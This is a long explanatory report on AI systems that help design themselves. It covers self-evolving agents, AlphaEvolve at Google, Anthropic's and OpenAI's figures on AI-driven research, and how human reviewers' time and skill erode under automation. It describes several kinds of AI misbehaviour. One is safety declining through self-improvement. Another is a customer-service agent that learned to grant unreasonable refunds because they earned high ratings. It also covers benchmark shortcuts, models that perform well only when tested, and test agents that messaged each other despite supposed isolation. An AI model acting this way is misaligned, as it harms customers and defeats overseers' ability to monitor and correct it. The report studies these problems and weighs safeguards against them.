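*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own harness but cannot modify the safeguards. One safeguard accepts only edits to the harness, and another scans the records of each evaluation for signs of cheating. The paper recommends also keeping safeguards out of the agent's control in real use, and reviewing the new code before anybody relies on it. An agent that cannot change the test can still find a weakness in it, as with the benchmark shortcuts that Ding and colleagues uncovered.

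The boundary also limits what self-improvement can achieve. Zhang and colleagues describe the fixed evaluation in *Hyperagents* as safer but an obstacle to full self-modification, and suggest letting future systems adapt it. A system that wrote harder tasks for itself, much as Clune proposed in 2019, might avoid the levelling-off they observed. But if it also decided what counts as success on those tasks, its owner would need other evidence that it was improving.

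### What happens to behaviour that nobody scores

A designer can also do harm without tampering with its test, if the test doesn't cover everything that matters. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent's safety changes when it improves itself for some other purpose. They distinguished four parts of an agent that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the way it organises its steps).

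For the model route, Shao and colleagues tested language models that had trained themselves on problems they had generated, using standard sets of harmful requests. All of the models gave safe answers less often than before the training. The researchers then trained two small models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually, even though the practice problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. An agent that operates a computer had avoided phishing websites before training itself, but lost this caution afterwards.

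For the memory route, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model, worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. For the workflow route, a search program called AFlow spent 20 rounds reorganising how a different model solved harmless programming exercises. Shao and colleagues measured how each system responded to requests for harmful code before and after, and then again with a simple remedy:

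| Route and measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow appeared harmless. It made three independent attempts and then selected an answer, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents. The selection step tended to pick the more detailed answer, which is sensible for an ordinary exercise. But if the request is harmful, the most detailed answer may also do the most damage.

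Two of the remedies were short instructions, one for the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and one for the selection step to consider safety. For the model route, Shao and colleagues tried a little extra safety training, which raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. Each remedy helped, but none restored the original level of safety.

The tool results are less relevant to self-improvement because the experiments had no baseline from before self-improvement. They show that agents are careless with tools, but not that self-improvement made them more careless. Across eight models, agents that made a tool for one task and reused it on another acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Shao and colleagues also made 371 test cases by hiding malicious code in eight popular software projects. The most cautious of six models refused to turn the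 code into a tool in only 7.3% of cases. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised that to 69.0%.

The example closest to the electricity company is a simulated customer-service agent that kept a memory of 100 rounds of conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when unsafe responses suddenly became much more common, so a person who tested it at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. A few rounds before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. If the electricity company let its assistant learn from customer ratings, the assistant could unlearn the ban on promising refunds in the same way.

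Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models memories of this kind in 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Several models, including GPT-5, chose an action that harmed the customer or the company in more than 60% of cases, and no model did so without the memories. However, they wrote the memories themselves, so the experiment shows that misleading memories are dangerous, but not how often an agent would form them.

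The evidence is strongest for the model route, where several models from different families got worse. For memory and workflow, the before-and-after figures come from one system each. A long list of programming tips might also make an agent less likely to refuse a harmful programming request no matter who wrote the list, so self-improvement may be only one cause of the problem. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may start from a different level and decline by a different amount.

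More recent work suggests that how a system redesigns itself matters. *Harmony Harness* (2026) compared several methods on secure programming, using a combined score labelled F&S. The unmodified agent scored 43.3. The winner of a search that rewrote the whole agent at once scored only 35.0, because it had adapted to the search tasks. Versions that changed separate parts of the agent reached 58.3. Like the limit of three components per repair in ADIAS, this result favours small changes over rewriting the whole system.

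### Putting safety into the score

The scoring in Shao and colleagues' memory and workflow experiments did not reward the optimisers for preserving refusals. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025), a program that designs multi-agent systems, can do so by rating each candidate on safety as well as on how well it does its job. It breeds new systems from earlier ones and keeps good examples of several different kinds, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest.

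*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that Rosser and Foerster improved safety by 79.4% this way. If that is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 10% to 18% or from 40% to 72%, so the figure alone doesn't show how safe the systems became. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, reports that the search converged better when it selected for both ability and safety than when it selected for only one, so pursuing safety need not make the search less successful.

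This makes the declines that Shao and colleagues measured look more like the result of an incomplete list of requirements than an inevitable effect of self-improvement. But the two sets of experiments used different systems and tests, so they don't show that adding safety to the score would have prevented those declines.

Safety also needs to be measured on tasks that were not used in the search. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) describes a program that designs harnesses to protect agents from attack. It selects a design using 30 tasks, then tests it on 100 others. When its developers changed the model that designed the harnesses, the finished agents remained about equally useful but differed widely in safety. A company that chose a design model by comparing only the usefulness of the resulting agents could easily miss the differences in safety.

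Designers can treat safety as a requirement as well as a score. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) suggests requiring each new version to pass safety tests before it designs the next one. Such a requirement would rule out an assistant that made forbidden promises, however many questions it answered correctly, as long as the tests included conversations likely to prompt them.

### Do flaws compound?

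In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, self-improvement "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what people intended. They argue that a flawed agent designs the next agent, which inherits the flaw and adds more, until the system is much worse than any single change would have made it.

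Flaws can add up without compounding in this sense. Suppose each generation introduces u new flaws on average, and each existing flaw leads to b further ones. If people or tests repair flaws faster than the existing ones cause new ones, b is negative. The expected number of flaws F then follows

F(next generation) = F + u + b × F

With u = 0.02, or one new flaw every 50 generations, the results are:

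| Generations | Repairs dominate (b = −0.10) | Flaws only add up (b = 0) | Flaws compound (b = 0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 19.4 |

The three cases would be almost indistinguishable after ten generations but enormously different after 80. The argument therefore depends on the value of b, which none of these experiments estimates.

Systems that redesign themselves clearly repair most flaws that lower their score. Nearly half of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could no longer edit code, and the system discarded them all. The hyperagent that accepted 99% of papers detected the imbalance in its own results, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after it corrected this. In both cases, people had supplied a score that exposed the fault.

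Shao and colleagues showed that safety, which the score did not measure, can decline, and that in self-training it keeps declining from step to step. This is good evidence that harm can accumulate, but not that a flawed designer builds a more flawed one, because their workflow experiment used a designer that never changed and their memory experiment lasted three rounds. Their customer-service agent went wrong after a single incident, which is also worrying because it leaves little time to notice a trend.

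Zhang and colleagues reported no harmful behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine apart from the case of the misleading score, though they were mainly measuring programming ability. Nobody has shown that its improvements compound either. The hope that they will is an extrapolation, since compounding requires each gain to make later gains larger, and the gains in *Hyperagents* levelled off. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* likewise found limits to what an agent can achieve by changing only its harness. If systems begin to retrain their own models, those limits may no longer apply, and we may lose the reassurance that people can read every change as code.

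Researchers could test the argument without building anything more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues have published the agents from *Hyperagents*, so others could run each generation through a safety test that the search never used. If scores fell faster with each generation, that would be the first direct evidence of compounding.

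## AI companies that use AI to design their own systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved agents that solved benchmark problems. In May 2025, Google's research laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced AlphaEvolve, a program that uses a related method. Google uses it on systems the company depends on every day, including the software that assigns work in its data centres and the chips on which it trains its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported that AI does much of the programming and research behind their new models. That work is far broader than the tasks given to AlphaEvolve, and harder to score.

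### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, include a diagram in which a person defines "What?" and the program figures out "How?". The person supplies a working piece of software, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes the evaluation function, which may return several scores. The starting code can be crude as long as it runs. The search then repeats five steps:

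1. It takes one earlier program from a database to improve, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the person has provided.
3. One of Google's Gemini language models proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. The evaluation function runs the edited program.
5. The new program enters the database with its scores.

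A fast Gemini model produces most of the proposals, and a slower, more capable one occasionally produces better ones. The search runs the harder tests only on proposals that do well on the easier ones, which saves time on weak ideas. Because the search needs thousands of proposals, rather than the millions an earlier DeepMind program needed, it can use around 100 hours of computing on a single proposal.

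Reusing earlier designs did little for Meta Agent Search, but it clearly helped AlphaEvolve. On two mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve did worse when Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time. This difference may arise because a mathematical score is exact, whereas an agent's score on a few dozen questions depends partly on luck, so the top-scoring design that the search builds on may not be the best one.

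### What it changed at Google

Novikov and colleagues describe four uses on Google's own systems:

| System | What could change | Score | Further checks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre scheduling | a formula that ranks machines | simulation of past workloads | recent workloads the search had not used, then measurement in service | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
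| Code for training Gemini | a rule for splitting up large multiplications | running time on real chips | problem sizes the search had not used | 23% faster code, 1% less training time |
| Chip design | the description of one arithmetic circuit | area and power | verification, and review by the chip's designers | unnecessary bits removed |
| Code that runs a large language model | instructions written by a compiler | running time | comparison with the old code on random inputs, then confirmation by experts | core step 32% faster |

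The scheduling result is short enough to examine in full. Each job needs some processor time and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no further job can use those processors. Google's scheduler, Borg, first finds the machines that could run a job, and a formula then ranks them. AlphaEvolve found this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest score gets the highest priority.

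Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3.0. Machine B has 16 processors and 20 gigabytes free, so c is 0.25, m is 0.8, and the score is −4.6. The formula ranks A higher. On B, the job would leave 12 processors free but only 4 gigabytes of memory.

A reader can also work out that the formula favours emptier machines over filling up busy ones, because a machine with 40 processors and 160 gigabytes free would score −2.2, better than A. An engineer who disagreed with that could object before the formula went into service. The code calls c and m "residuals", although they measure what the job uses and not what remains, but that mistake is easy to spot in seven lines.

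Google could instead have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to place each job. Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They give no figures for how much better it performed. If a network began to leave memory unused, engineers would have to experiment on it to find out why, whereas they can trace the formula's behaviour to one of its four terms. This supports Rudin's view that a readable model need not be less accurate, at least for a decision that depends on four numbers.

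The formula still doesn't come with a design rationale. The only reason anyone can give for weighting its four terms equally is that this version did best in the simulator. But an auditor with access to the simulator could change a weight and see the effect, which is a much better position than the one Flint feared.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a formula that saves 0.7% of Google's computing capacity and had been in use for over a year when it was announced. That saving amounts to 7,000 machines in every million, so it is valuable only because Google has so many. The paper also reports that making one piece of code run 23% faster cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the code had accounted for only about 5% of that time. The technical paper says the search replaced several months of engineering work, while the announcement says weeks.

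The chip result was smaller still. Other software that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier.

### Why these tasks suited automation

In each case, a computer could score a candidate reliably and with little computation. Google's engineers had also arranged the work so that most bad candidates could only be slow or wasteful. The scheduling formula ranks only machines that Borg has already found capable of running the job, so a poor formula can't send a job to a machine that can't run it. The rule for splitting up multiplications affects their speed but not their results.

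The compiler-written instructions had no such protection, because editing them could change the answer. Comparing old and new code on random inputs would catch most errors, but Novikov and colleagues also had human experts confirm that the final version, found by automatic search, was correct for every possible input.

The electricity company could use the same arrangement for some of its decisions. For example, it could run a search for a cheaper way to store old conversations that returns every one unchanged. It could not use such a search for the requirement "do not mislead customers", because no program can reliably score whether a system meets it. Novikov and colleagues accept that their method doesn't cover work that requires manual experiments.

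Writing the scoring function can also take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve on research problems and spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the scores until the program produced valid solutions. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper whose experiments used AlphaEvolve, states that "correctness is inseparable from the specification of the scoring function". A company that counts only the days of automated search will therefore overestimate the time it has saved.

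Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) reports that the program of that name has become a regular tool for designing the company's chips. In two days, the program found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also reduced unnecessary data writing in Spanner, one of Google's databases, by 20%.

Outside its own infrastructure, Google applied the program to a model that calculates how to run an electricity grid within its physical limits. The share of cases in which the model found a workable solution rose from 14% to over 88%. The payments company Klarna used the program to double the training speed of one of its largest models. FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the original routes totalled only about 145,000 kilometres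 a year. Google selected these examples from its successes, so they don't show how often the program fails to find anything useful.

The update also quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of chips. Engineers can verify that such a circuit gives the right outputs even if none of them would have thought of it. But they may find it harder to modify later, which is the beginning of the intellectual debt that Lawrence describes.

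### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic delegates work to AI across its whole research and development, whereas Google gave AlphaEvolve one formula or circuit at a time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

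The 80% is a share of lines, so it doesn't measure who made the design decisions. An engineer who works out a solution and has Claude type it adds as much to the figure as one who gives Claude the whole problem. The figure may also be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its source and some of the other 20% comes from other automatic tools.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

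Claude does best when the task resembles one of AlphaEvolve's. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting such gains in real training, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

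Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had chosen the wrong direction, and had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, it would still prefer the researcher's choice more often than not.

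In September, Anthropic published a direct estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". It used a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions and results:

| Level | Meaning | Share of the work, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
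| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use without a person | none of the work measured |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | more than 64% |
| AL2 and below | less AI involvement | less than 10% |

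The AL3 figure follows from Anthropic's statement that AI collaborates or leads in more than 90% of the work. In February, Claude led less than 1% of it.

Some headlines implied more than these definitions support. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* is accurate if readers know that "leads" includes work that a human assigns and supervises. A person has still decided that the task is worth doing. As with the bank's loan program, though, some of the choices Claude makes along the way may be requirements that nobody noticed.

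Anthropic based the estimate on internal records, such as workplace Slack messages, and notes that its own models rated the work. Using models makes it practical to rate a very large amount of work every month, but an unnoticed change in how Claude interprets "most of a task" could look like a change in the work. People could test for this by rating a sample themselves and comparing their ratings with Claude's.

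### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026, in a post called *Research acceleration*, that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. By this it means a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based this judgement on its own measurements, and says that people still set its research priorities. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

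Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the AI's successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Because the figure covers only successful tasks, it doesn't measure how often people stepped in and the task failed anyway. It also doesn't distinguish a reminder about a file name from a correction that rescued the whole experiment. An auditor would want to know which kind was more common, because a system that occasionally needs rescuing from a wrong conclusion is much riskier to leave alone than one that gets stuck and asks for help.

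OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are hard to compare because one company counts interventions in long tasks and the other rates who led the work. A task in which a person intervened twice might still count as AL4. But both companies describe much the same division of labour, in which people choose the questions and AI does a growing share of the work that follows.

### When AI designs the safeguards for AI

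Some of the delegated work is AI safety research. Anthropic describes an experiment from April 2026 in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The measure of success was

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the weak supervisor scored 60% and the strong model 80%, a method that reached 70% would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings and recovered 97%.

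The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week would have worked about 80, so the comparison partly reflects extra effort. That effort was cheap, since the computing cost $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. A more important limitation is that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and the scoring method.

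Because the researchers already had the correct answers, they could compute the ceiling and see how close the agents had come. Nobody will have a full set of correct answers for a system that is more capable than its supervisors, so nobody will be able to calculate this score. The agents solved an easier version of the problem, because the researchers had to remove the hardest part to measure anything.

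People want safeguards because they are unsure whether they can trust an AI system. If a similar system designs the safeguards and also judges whether they work, people can trust the result only if they already trust that system. This concern applies to Google too, because its 2026 update lists safety measures for advanced AI models among AlphaEvolve's uses.

At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, reviews every proposed change for faults, judges whether programming sessions succeeded and rates how much of the research it leads. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service and found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of them. The company describes these as mistakes that its engineers had missed, so the result doesn't show how well Claude finds faults in code it wrote itself.

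A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Let s be the share of faults that the reviewer can't see because it has the same blind spots as the writer, and let m be the share of the other faults that it misses in one reading. After k independent readings, the share of faults that remain is

s + (1 − s) × mᵏ

Suppose an AI reviewer has a 20% chance of missing any fault outside its blind spots each time it reads the code. If it shares no blind spots with the model that wrote the code, it misses 20% of faults after one reading and 4% after two. If 30% of the faults fall in a shared blind spot, it misses 44% after one reading and 33% after two, and more readings can't bring that below 30%. A different model, a person or a physical test might find the faults in the blind spot at the first attempt.

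The circularity is therefore not an argument against all AI safety research by AI. Gemini helped speed up its own training, and the circularity was not a concern because a clock measured the running time. Safeguards can have similar outside checks. If an AI designs a filter against requests for harmful code, people can collect such requests themselves and count how many get through. They can also plant known faults in a system and see whether an AI reviewer finds them. Outside checks are hardest to devise for behaviour that people can't easily recognise, such as a model performing well only when it detects a test.

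People who favour automating this research can also point out that human researchers are few and slow compared with the systems they study. If AI speeds up everything except safety work, safeguards will fall further behind. Anthropic says that future models may find solutions that people have not reached, but also that rare faults may compound as models build their successors. It acknowledges that people may not be able to tell which is happening.

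AI already seems to have a larger role in safety research than in other research at Anthropic, judging by the company's figures on computing. Mint reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that AI drove. AI therefore drove about twice as large a share of safety computing as of research computing overall. If it drove a fifth of all the computing, for example, it drove two-fifths of the safety computing. The Business Times adds that when work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, so the true safety shares may be higher.

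### What outsiders can check

Nearly all the figures on AI research at these companies come from the companies themselves. Nolan (2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its June post, which called for the option of an industry-wide pause, while preparing to sell shares to the public. Impressive automation figures could attract investors, though the same post warned at length that people might lose control of the technology. The timing is more a reason to seek independent evidence than to think the figures are false.

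METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR warns that Anthropic's risk report relies substantially on evidence that is not public, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR was able to examine some of this evidence, but its readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

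Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators could test the 26% figure directly by rating a sample of the work themselves.

Anthropic has also begun to describe how much an auditor would have to check. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint. A monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A separate system selects roughly 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of them. Without knowing how many harmful actions the monitor let through, nobody can tell from the low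 blocking rate whether the agents behave well or the monitor misses a lot.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, surveyed the whole industry for RAND, a nonprofit research institution. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems contributing to their own improvement. They found in October 2026 that several leading companies have AI write most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. This agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI report. A company might, however, have such a system without announcing it.

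Sarma and colleagues could not determine how much AI is speeding up AI research, because companies, from the leading developers to hardware vendors, don't systematically report three things:

- what share of their research and development they have automated
- how much computing power they devote to experiments that AI directs
- how much of the improvement in their models comes from ideas that AI produced

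Anthropic's index addresses the first of these, for one company. The published shares of safety computing give only an upper limit for the second. AI-driven work can't have used more than about half of the research computing that week, because otherwise its safety portion alone would have exceeded the total for safety. The third matters most for judging whether AI is designing its successors, but neither number helps with it, since Claude could write nearly all the code for ideas that came entirely from people.

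Google knows that a rule found by AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, because engineers could compare training with and without it. Most research ideas are harder to isolate, because a new model contains many changes at once and a researcher may get an idea from Claude's summary of an experiment that another researcher suggested. Before testing each change, companies could still record who proposed it, much as ADIAS keeps a history of every repair.

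Sarma and colleagues also regard research agents as a security problem already, whatever the pace of progress. These agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence the systems the company builds next. Agents can also cause trouble without an attacker. METR reported that in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's test agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged messages and organised themselves in a way nobody had designed.

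## What happens to the people who check the designs

Most of the safeguards described so far rely on a person, such as an engineer who reads the winning program or a head of lending who approves a design. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can leave such people less able to do their job. Her examples came from industrial plants and flight decks.

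Designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers couldn't automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over needs more skill than ordinary running, because the plant is already behaving strangely, but an operator who no longer runs the plant gets less practice. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

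Watching is difficult too. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An operator also can't check every decision of a computer that decides faster and better than they do, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

A design reviewer is in a better position than a plant operator in an emergency, because the reviewer can stop, run a test and come back the next day. But the reviewer still needs time to read the design, skill to judge it, and knowledge of why the system is built as it is. A company can lose any one of these without losing the others.

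### Time to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the pull requests each engineer merged within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The paper's cautious estimate is that AI use by itself multiplied output by about 1.46.

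The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives approximate numbers:

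| What human reviewers did | Of every 100 changes in early 2025 | Of the 310 changes that replaced them by April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but nine times as many changes received no human review. The median change had grown from 35 lines to 61, yet the typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month and approved twice as many without comment. Approving without comment isn't necessarily careless, since a good change may need none, but reviewers seem to have run out of time for close reading.

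The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

A flat revert rate also doesn't show that anybody still understood the system. Developers revert a change when they notice it has broken something. In the example of Lawrence's bank, the budgeting tool's safety margin caused wrong refusals, but nobody would have reverted it because it worked as its team intended. The merge rate is an even weaker guide, because it can stay high when reviewers look less closely. The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. By He and colleagues' estimate, AI use raised each developer's reverts to 1.4 times their earlier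 number and pull requests to 1.8 times.

This was one company, unusually keen on AI, and most of its changes were to ordinary software. But if the electricity company let a design agent revise its assistant every week, those revisions would go into the same kind of queue.

Reading everything quickly is a poor way to use scarce time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out the AI's strengths and weaknesses, or to focus on borderline cases.

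### The shortcuts developers take

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All had experience with software agents, and 12 used them every day. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for their agents, planned the work with them and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched the agents work. When reviewing, they took four shortcuts:

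- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's summary or its stated reasons for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

The testing shortcut is the easiest to defend. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests captured everything the product's owner wanted. The electricity company can't write such tests for "do not mislead customers", so its reviewers would still have to read. Another developer gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only to the extent that they don't miss the same problems.

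More time to check a design doesn't always make up for a lack of expertise. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line, and the code "looked legit". Somebody who knew Go might have spotted a fault much faster.

One developer took no shortcuts and approved every line individually, because colleagues made decisions that depended on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked. The interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through, and most of the tasks were small. Agents can now work for much longer without help, so reviewers have more to skim.

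### Skill to review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and sums it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve a long series of mostly harmless actions stop paying attention, and people who delegate their work lose practice at it. The agents could then get worse too. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, a tired reviewer who approves a confident, easily skimmed plan rewards the agent for writing more plans like it.

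But reviewing is also practice. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. Most (82%) reported spending less time writing code, and the engineers' attention had shifted from creating software to verifying it. Engineers who verify more could become better at it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer left comments in as many reviews as before, so there was no obvious loss of practice in careful reviewing.

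The disagreement is about whether people can judge designs well without making any. Bainbridge thought an operator's knowledge develops only through using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. An engineer who has chosen a memory design and later had to repair it knows what to look for in the next one, while one who only approves memory designs may never hear how they turned out.

Experiments on programmers mostly show that people learn less when AI does the work. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people who had AI help with an unfamiliar coding task scored 17% lower on a later skills test, and those who delegated everything learned least. *Brainrot* (2026) adds that some of the experiment's 52 participants became weaker with AI than without it at reading and debugging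 code, the skills a reviewer needs.

In another experiment, by Sankaranarayanan, 77% of the people who had used AI without restriction failed when they had to maintain software without it, compared with 39% of those whose AI help was more structured. This suggests that the kind of help matters, though the comparison doesn't include people who never had AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports much larger randomised experiments, in which 1,222 participants solved mathematics problems or answered questions about a text. They did better with AI at first, but their performance dropped sharply when they had to continue without it. The paper warns against assuming that this happens with every task.

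It is much less certain whether experts lose skills they already have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses the best-known evidence, a study of experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors found a relevant growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. An earlier randomised trial also found that this kind of assistance did not help doctors detect more growths, which makes it less clear why they would have come to depend on it.

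Research on pilots supports half of Bainbridge's prediction. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Reviewing a design depends entirely on the skills that weakened. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that staff who plan radiation treatment for cancer also became worse at planning by hand and at checking the quality of plans, but its evidence consists of interviews and an informal exercise.

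*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) explains why a better checking tool need not make people worse at checking. Their skill declines only if the tool reduces their practice so much that they forget faster than they learn. Suppose, with invented figures, that

skill next month = 0.95 × skill now + 0.05 × practice

and that both skill and practice start at 1. If practice drops to 0.5, skill falls by only 2.5% in the first month but by 23% in a year. An experiment that lasts an afternoon would miss nearly all of this. The paper proposes giving a tool to teams in random order, planting errors, and measuring over time how well each team finds them unaided.

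The evidence does not yet fully support Mitchell and colleagues' slogan. AI can clearly prevent beginners from learning, which matters because beginners become the next generation of reviewers. Experienced reviewers plausibly lose their skill too, but no field study of software engineers has demonstrated this.

### Can AI reviewers make up the difference?

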